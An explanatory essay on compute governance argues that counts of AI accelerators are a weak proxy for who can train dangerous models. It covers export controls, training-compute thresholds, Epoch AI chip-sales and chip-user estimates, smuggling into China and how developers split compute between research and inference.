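# Why counting AI accelerators is a poor proxy for who can train dangerous models

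## Chips, computation and the rules that use them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development through the computing power it needs. Much of it relies on counting chips. Governments count them when they set export quotas, and researchers count them when they estimate which company or country could train a powerful model next. Counting chips is appealing because they are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and bought, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. But governments that count chips usually want to know who could train a model capable of serious harm, and that also depends on a good deal of engineering.

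*Accelerators*, also called AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A modern AI model is a neural network, which for practical purposes is a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer multiplies the input by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. An accelerator can do many thousands of these multiplications at a time, far more than an ordinary processor.

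Training sets the values of the weights. Software feeds the network a batch of data, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. A *training run* is that process from start to finish. For a large language model, it uses thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Because they are all adjusting the same model, the accelerators have to exchange results constantly over the links between them, called the interconnect.

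*Pre-training* is the first large stage of training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. *Post-training* comes next and consists of fine-tuning on narrower examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describes these later steps as far less demanding than pre-training, which was truer of the early chatbots than of models that go through long reinforcement learning. Running the finished model is *inference*. A single answer takes almost no computation compared with a training run, but the article notes that the total for a widely used model can exceed the computation used to train it by several orders of magnitude. The same accelerators can often be used for either training or inference.

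### An amount and a speed

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures an amount of computation. *FLOP/s*, operations per second, measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, FLOP/s is the speedometer reading. People often confuse the two, partly because the plural "FLOPs" looks like an abbreviation of the speed. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an essay on Chinese computing power, uses "FLOPs" for operations per second, whereas writers on AI law mostly use it for the total.

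The slip matters here because a chip has a speed and a training run has an amount. Nobody can get from one to the other without knowing how long the chips ran and how much of their speed went into the model:

> training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × time × share of peak that reaches the model

Peak throughput is a chip's theoretical maximum speed at a stated numerical precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits usually makes the chip faster. Real runs fall well short of the peak, and engineers call the share they achieve *utilization*.

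Take Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU whose peak is 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Suppose 40% of that reaches the model and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. One chip then contributes

9.89×10^14 × 0.40 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^21 FLOP.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, therefore needs about 3,250 H100s, and a run of 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold, needs about 32,500.

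These baseline figures change with the assumed length of the run and the utilization. Half as many chips could do the same work in 180 days, while a 90-day run at 20% utilization would need twice the baseline number. An inventory of chips gives the first factor in the identity, and if it lists the chip models it also gives the second. The other two, utilization and time, depend on how the owner uses the hardware, so anyone who sets a threshold in chips has to guess them.

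### Rules that limit or count hardware

The best-known hardware test came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) describes a computing cluster in a single data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second between the machines and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. About 101,000 H100 chips would reach that speed. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose a better test, a model counted as potentially useful for malicious cyber activity if its developer trained it on such a cluster using more than 10^26 operations. At 40% utilization, a cluster with exactly the threshold speed would need 29 days to perform that many operations.

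The networking condition is the most thoughtful part of the test because it distinguishes a single cluster from 101,000 chips scattered over twenty buildings. The test no longer applies, because President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

A week before that, the outgoing administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put quotas on countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed them as numbers of chips. Eighteen close allies and partners faced no limit. In most other countries, buyers without a special authorization could together acquire up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. China and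 other countries of concern stayed under much stricter controls.

Legally, though, the quota was set in "total processing performance" rather than in chips, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The default allocation was 790 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 790 million by that score gives the famous figure of 50,000, which is therefore a count of H100s. A country buying chips with twice the score would have exhausted its quota at 25,000.

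Even in that better unit, the quota tracks training compute only loosely. Under the baseline assumptions, 50,000 H100s all working on one model would produce 1.5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, well above the American threshold. The rule also exempted orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs from licensing and from the quota. The White House associated these orders with universities, medical institutions and research organizations, but 1,700 H100s at 40% utilization pass 10^25 FLOP in under six months.

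Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" because Commerce had not completed the steps to withdraw it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also reports that the rule has not been formally withdrawn, and adds that the older licence requirements for China still apply.

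For China, a newer rule from January 2026 matters more. According to Lawfare, it moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and it caps the volume at half of what the seller ships to US customers. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that if Nvidia has sold two million H200s, 85% of them to US customers, China could buy up to 850,000. The cap is based on commercial sales rather than the size of a training run.

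Some in Congress would rather limit China's total computing power. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary proposing that the United States hold that total to 10% of its own, counting both Chinese-made chips and imports. He criticized earlier controls for focusing on types of chips rather than the total, and warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). But he also compared raw chip counts, setting the 200,000 Ascend chips at most that Huawei was expected to make in 2025 against the "around 14 million AI chips" that US companies were deploying, without converting them to a common measure of computing power.

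The bill that followed in April 2026, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) or SCALE Act, is more careful. It would bar the export of any chip that performs above 110% of the best chip China can make in large enough quantities to meet a quarter of annual demand among the countries of concern. The bill also keeps an aggregate test and tightens the figure, although ChinaTalk reads it as a retreat from the aggregate cap. Any licence that would push adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the American total would face a presumption of denial, a limit that the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) lists among the bill's main safeguards. The tally would include hardware that Chinese companies use through the cloud, wherever it is located, and Commerce would have to measure interconnect and memory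 as well as processing power.

By June 2026 the SCALE Act had got no further than its introduction, according to the tracker in AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026). Other chip bills have moved faster. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of them to the year-end defense bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays from Politico. The main one, by the account in Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, which is a limit on the quality of chips and not on their number. (The Chip Security Act, another proposal, is about verifying where chips are.)

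### Rules that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold by training run. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. This is the firmest threshold anywhere, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed it as in force in September 2026. It applies regardless of how many chips the developer owns, so a company that rents all of its chips is still covered.

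The US federal threshold of 10^26 operations ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The Diffusion Rule contained another threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce does not enforce that requirement either.

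State laws still use the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's governor vetoed an early version, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26, and its duties are due to start in January 2027.

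The thresholds make the definition of training compute look more settled than it is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that researchers who estimate training compute usually count only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and post-training. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Two people can therefore correctly calculate different totals for the same model.

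### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They find computing power much easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. It is *detectable*, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. It is *excludable*, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. It is *quantifiable*, because people can measure, report and verify it. A handful of companies also dominate several steps in making the chips, so governments have few companies to monitor. The paper explores policies that include an international registry of AI chips and the use of public information about computing power to estimate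 what different actors can build.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* adds two reasons that are specific to training compute. A developer can estimate it before the run starts, when no one can yet estimate the model's abilities, and large runs cost so much that a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. The article still recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

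These are good arguments, but "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of computation used to train a model. Detectability and excludability are primarily properties of the hardware, since satellites can spot data centers and customs officers can stop shipments of chips. To apply a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, someone has to measure the computation used in a training run. The owner of 32,500 H100s may have trained nothing with them, and detecting the chips does not make a training run detectable.

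In practice, regulators learn about training runs from the developers who conduct them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Outsiders who don't trust a developer, or who are assessing a rival country, have only the hardware to go on, so they use chip counts as a proxy for the training runs that the law covers.

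### From a chip count to a dangerous model

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI, because AI is a parallel problem and China can simply put four or ten times as many chips together. A ChinaTalk essay responds with two imaginary countries that each own two million *H100-equivalents*, a unit that converts any accelerator's peak throughput into a number of H100s. One country has about 1.55 million physical chips, with 300,000 of the newest in a few purpose-built data centers. The other has about seven million, mostly old or weak, and its 50,000 best chips are spread over several sites. According to the essay, only the country with fewer chips can train the next generation of models. The thought experiment shows that ranking countries by number of chips can put them in the wrong order, and that converting to a common unit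 may not fix this, though it doesn't establish what the real China can do.

The claim to be tested, then, is that a count of accelerators reveals who can train a dangerous model. It needs all of the following inferences to hold:

1. The count includes the chips that exist, and its unit reflects what they can do.
2. The actor credited with the chips is the one using them, and is using them for training.
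3. A known share of their peak speed reaches the run, for a known length of time.
4. The chips can work together on a single model.
5. The training compute that results buys a predictable level of capability.
6. A model at that level is dangerous, and a model below it is not.

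## What a count of accelerators measures

The word "compute" can refer to at least four quantities. Suppose a company has bought 1,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips and switched on 700 of them. That makes 1,000 units sold and 700 installed. Each chip can perform about 4.6×10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the 700 have a combined peak throughput of 3.2×10^18 operations per second. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so they also amount to 1,610 H100-equivalents. A headline about the company's compute could correctly use any of these four numbers.

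Estimates of the world's total usually start from units sold, because sales show up in company accounts.

### From revenue to chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. Chip companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so the researchers work backwards from money. For Nvidia, Epoch AI does this in three steps:

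1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for "compute" products, which excludes most networking equipment, and remove a few percent for software and cloud services. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.
2. Divide that revenue among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia tells investors. The company said, for example, that its Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that year.
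3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price. For the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000 per chip in 2024.

At those prices, $10 billion of Hopper revenue could represent about 312,000 to 400,000 chips. Large customers negotiate discounts, and Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so the revenue figure also includes other server parts.

Nvidia has provided one check. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set their prices partly to fit Huang's number. When Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made prices too high, the Hopper count rose above Nvidia's figure, so it raised its price assumptions and ended up with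 almost the same total as before. Blackwell is the better test, and there the model was about 15% too low. (Huang actually said 6 million Blackwells. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package as separate GPUs.)

The estimates for other companies are less certain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2 to 3 million, based on a judgment that the approximately 1.3 million chips known to be in two large data-center campuses were roughly half the total. Amazon then disclosed some volumes, and in March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate from 2.5 million to 1.4 million, well below the original range.

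A chip count can also be nearly right when the estimate of computing power is far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. Its revision raised the estimated number of chips by only 5%, but their combined computing power by 36%.

Analysts disagree even about how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. Estimates range from the Commerce Department's 200,000 to about 800,000, which is close to the figure that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected and You and colleagues adopted. You and colleagues suspect that the Commerce figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. John Moolenaar used the Commerce figure when he compared Huawei's output with 14 million American chips.

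Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures match by coincidence, because powerful new chips made up for weak old ones, and the match will not last. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google, worth 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for its estimates where it can, and the top of the interval is usually about twice the bottom.

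*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were around 4 million H100-equivalents. If the trend held, cumulative sales passed 31 million by the middle of 2026 and reached about 39 million by the end of September.

### Sold and running

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many chips were running at the end of 2025 by assuming a delay between sale and operation. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

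The gap is this wide because the industry is growing quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a fifth of all the computing power sold by the end of that year was sold in its last three months. On the 2026 trend, a one-quarter delay would leave about 8 million H100-equivalents idle at the end of September, twice as many as at the end of 2025.

There is little evidence on the true delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery for chips to start earning money. By late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia can book a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it ships them to a server manufacturer, so the full delay may be longer than CoreWeave's installation time.

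A shortage of electricity can also delay the use of chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the chips in its database at launch in January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and a data center typically needs about twice the power rating of its chips. Epoch AI notes that chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot supply that power. The number now in warehouses is much harder to establish, because Epoch AI does not give one and CoreWeave's installation times cannot be used to infer a total for the whole industry.

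Estimates based on data centers instead of sales don't settle the total either. Liang (2026) reports an Epoch AI tally of more than 60 very large data centers with about 12 million H100-equivalents of capacity, or 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide in July 2026. That implies a world total of about 44 million, well above the roughly 31 million that the sales trend gives for mid-2026. The most likely reason is that the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

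### Smuggled chips

Smuggling changes which country has the chips but has little effect on the world total, since the manufacturer records the sale either way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the upper bound more than half.

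The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from one case, in which prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Another large part is GPUs unaccounted for at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The researchers then scaled up the total to include undetected cases. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one handles. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well, though both rely on some of the same cases.

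The most important and least certain input is the share of diversion that investigators have detected. Epoch AI assumes it is about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of chip smuggling is hidden. If the visible part is 300,000 H100-equivalents, the total is 600,000 if 50% is hidden and 3 million if 90% is. Feldgoise treats the known cases as a minimum, but Epoch AI does not, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China.

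Earlier estimates are in the same range. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended that work through 2025 and arrived at 378,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 is 23% higher. In computing power, the gap is 47% (663,000 H100-equivalents against 452,000), because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

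China's total depends on what one includes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports 2.7 million H100-equivalents from a tally of shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds. It also estimates 2.8 million based on how much computing power China's AI companies seem to need, though its author admits this figure involves a good deal of guessing. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million, excluding foreign clouds.

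### Adding unlike chips together

Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The dense figure excludes the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. Going by Epoch AI's totals, Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77, and Nvidia's older A100 as 0.32. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules for China, counts as about 0.15.

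Export controls use a different unit, total processing performance, which the AI Diffusion Rule used to set its quotas. It is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits per operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. A multiply-accumulate (one multiplication and one addition) counts as two operations. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a seller can't change its score by quoting one precision instead of the other.

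Executive Order 14110 had no such correction. It set its cluster test at 10^20 operations per second without naming a precision, and the number of chips that meets the test varies tenfold:

| Precision | H100s needed | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 10,000 |

The training software determines which row applies. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, and engineers have to keep the rounding errors from spoiling the model. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

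Both units also leave out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. To produce an answer, a chip must fetch billions of weights but does only a few operations with each, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Pre-training depends more on raw arithmetic, so H100-equivalents are a better measure for it. Reinforcement learning is more like running agents, because the model has to generate many attempts.

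A unit count describes some newer designs poorly. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of GPUs, but it counts as one chip. Groq's processors keep the weights in SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip, and have no external high-bandwidth memory. They can move data at 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a B200. The January 2026 export rule for China limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second, in addition to limiting processing performance. But the bandwidth limit applies only to DRAM, the usual external memory, so a chip that relied entirely on SRAM would count as having zero bandwidth.

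### Two countries with the same total

ChinaTalk imagines two countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, that each have 2 million H100-equivalents but very different chips. Nvidiana has 300,000 of the newest chips, 600,000 H100s and H800s, and 650,000 older ones. Huaweiopolis has 50,000 of the newest chips, 450,000 mid-tier chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, and nearly 6.5 million weaker ones such as the H20.

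ChinaTalk gives three reasons to think that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of models and that extra chips would not help Huaweiopolis catch up.

Comparisons between chips also depend on numerical precision. The newest chips calculate with 4-bit numbers at twice their 8-bit speed, and older chips don't get this speedup, so an 8-bit comparison can understate Nvidiana's computing power. If a training run can use 4-bit arithmetic throughout, the newest chips are twice as fast as the 8-bit comparison suggests.

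The argument from memory bandwidth is weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk points out that an Ascend 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second and a B200 moves 8, but a B200 also counts as more than three times as many H100-equivalents. Per H100-equivalent, the 910C has about 4.2 terabytes per second and the B200 has 3.2. Since the two countries are assumed to have the same number of H100-equivalents, a stock of 910Cs would have more memory bandwidth than a stock of B200s.

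The remaining objection, about the network, is the serious one. A country with weaker chips has to spread a model over more of them, and the chips spend more time exchanging data over links much slower than their own memory. How much this matters depends on how engineers connect the chips and divide the work. ChinaTalk also makes things harder for Huaweiopolis by scattering its best 50,000 chips over several sites, but the country could reverse that choice.

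Huang's view is that numbers can make up for quality, because China has plenty of energy to run the extra chips. He has an interest in saying so, since his company wants to sell to China. He also cited China's 60% share of the world's "mainstream" chips, which is beside the point. Those are the chips in cars and washing machines, and ChinaTalk calculates that a B200 is roughly 20,000 times as fast as a typical one. (It credits the B200 with twice the dense 8-bit speed that Epoch AI's conversion implies, but 10,000 would do just as well.)

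With real accelerators, Huang's argument holds up better. Suppose Huaweiopolis's middle tier consists entirely of Ascend 910Bs, at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, and that only 20% of their peak speed reaches the model. In 90 days, 450,000 of them would perform

4.5×10^5 × 3.2×10^14 × 0.20 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 2.2×10^26 FLOP.

That is twice the threshold in California's law, and a tenth of those chips would still reach twice the European threshold. Huaweiopolis might never catch up with Nvidiana and still train a model that worries regulators, if enough of its chips can work on one training run. ChinaTalk's question is who will have the most powerful model, and for that the quality of the best chips probably matters most. A government worried about a fixed level of danger should take Huang's argument more seriously, because a slower country can reach that level later or with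 more hardware.

China's data centers are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger would have about 98,000. At 20% utilization, it could still perform 10^26 operations in two months.

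## Who uses the chips, and for what

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI models, but they rent almost all of the accelerators they use. Epoch AI's database of chip owners lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so the chips OpenAI uses appear mostly under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and those Anthropic uses appear mostly under Amazon and Google. Ranking developers by that database would put both companies near the bottom.

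There can also be more than one company between a chip's owner and its user. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and the database doesn't record which country a chip is in.

For Google and Meta, counting by owner instead overstates how much computing power their AI labs have. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, but its main AI lab, Google DeepMind, has to share them. Google told investors that just over half of its machine-learning computing power would go to its cloud business in 2026. Part of that runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. The rest goes to DeepMind and to products such as recommender systems, which choose the ads and videos that people see. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and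 outside analysts thought that recommender systems took about half of its AI computing power in mid-2025. These systems are now large neural networks, and Epoch AI thinks they could easily be adding tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta's revenue.

### Estimates for five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. SpaceX has acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

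| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that the company disclosed. As a check, it makes a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gives 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. However, Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. The document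 suggests several explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent companies divide up their chips.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each used more than SpaceXAI, but the intervals for the other seven pairs of developers overlap, so the intervals alone don't establish their order. DeepMind, for example, might have been well ahead of everyone with 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or behind both OpenAI and Anthropic with 1 million.

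Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, and that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, OpenAI had about a 60% chance of being ahead of DeepMind, and Anthropic had about an 8% chance of being ahead of OpenAI. The intervals alone therefore don't quite justify "almost certainly", though the cloud bills support it. Overlapping intervals can also exaggerate the doubt about who was ahead when two estimates share an error. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI believes, for instance, the totals for all its large customers rise together.

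In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The later medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of what was running at the time if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and 51% if it was two. With the longer delay, the true share would probably be a little lower than 51%, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. The rest of the world's chips are used by smaller developers and companies that run freely downloadable models, and for recommender systems and work on images, biology and robotics. The world total is therefore much larger than what the leading developers could put into training.

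The ranking may already have changed. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at about threefold a year.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is a data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX leased all of it to Anthropic in May 2026, and that Anthropic said it would have access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Epoch AI rates the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days.

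When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it still owned the chips and they stayed where they were, so a list of owners would not show the change. If nothing else had changed since the end of 2025, the lease would have cut SpaceXAI's available computing power from 615,000 H100-equivalents to 339,000 and raised Anthropic's from 1.19 million to 1.47 million. Anthropic would have gone from having about twice as much computing power as SpaceXAI to having more than four times as much.

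The contract determines how easily Anthropic could lose access to the chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the US securities regulator. In June, SpaceX put the price at $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbor, Colossus 2. After the first three months, either company could leave on 90 days' notice. By October, the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion in total, with a monthly price of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The notice period is still 90 days, but neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

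SpaceX therefore has no contractual right to take any of the chips back before about April 2027. The chips should count as Anthropic's for a training run that starts in January, but they might be SpaceX's again for one that starts the following summer. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if the agreements ended.

SpaceX may have given up less training capacity than the number of chips suggests. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), lists Colossus 2 as the training site for its next model, Grok 5. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Anthropic may not have wanted the chips for training. Its post *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute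 deal with SpaceX* announced the deal alongside higher limits for customers, so much of the new capacity probably went to inference.

### Inference, experiments and final runs

Developers use their computing power both to serve customers and to do research and development. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development that year, or about 60% of the total, and $2.7 billion on inference. The research share has since gone up. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

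Developers use most of their research computing power to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they later abandon. Less than half goes to final training runs, which produce the models they release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research budget goes to final runs at three companies:

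| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their accounts when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax rents all of its research computing and Z.ai appears to rent most of it, so a count of chips by owner would miss them too.

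The accounts give the total spent on computing for research but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu worked that out from estimates of each model's training compute:

> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For pre-training, the researchers assumed 15% to 35% utilization and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, would cost about $22 million at 25% utilization and $2 an hour. Across the full ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. To allow for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They compared each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, since companies pay for computing some months before a model comes out.

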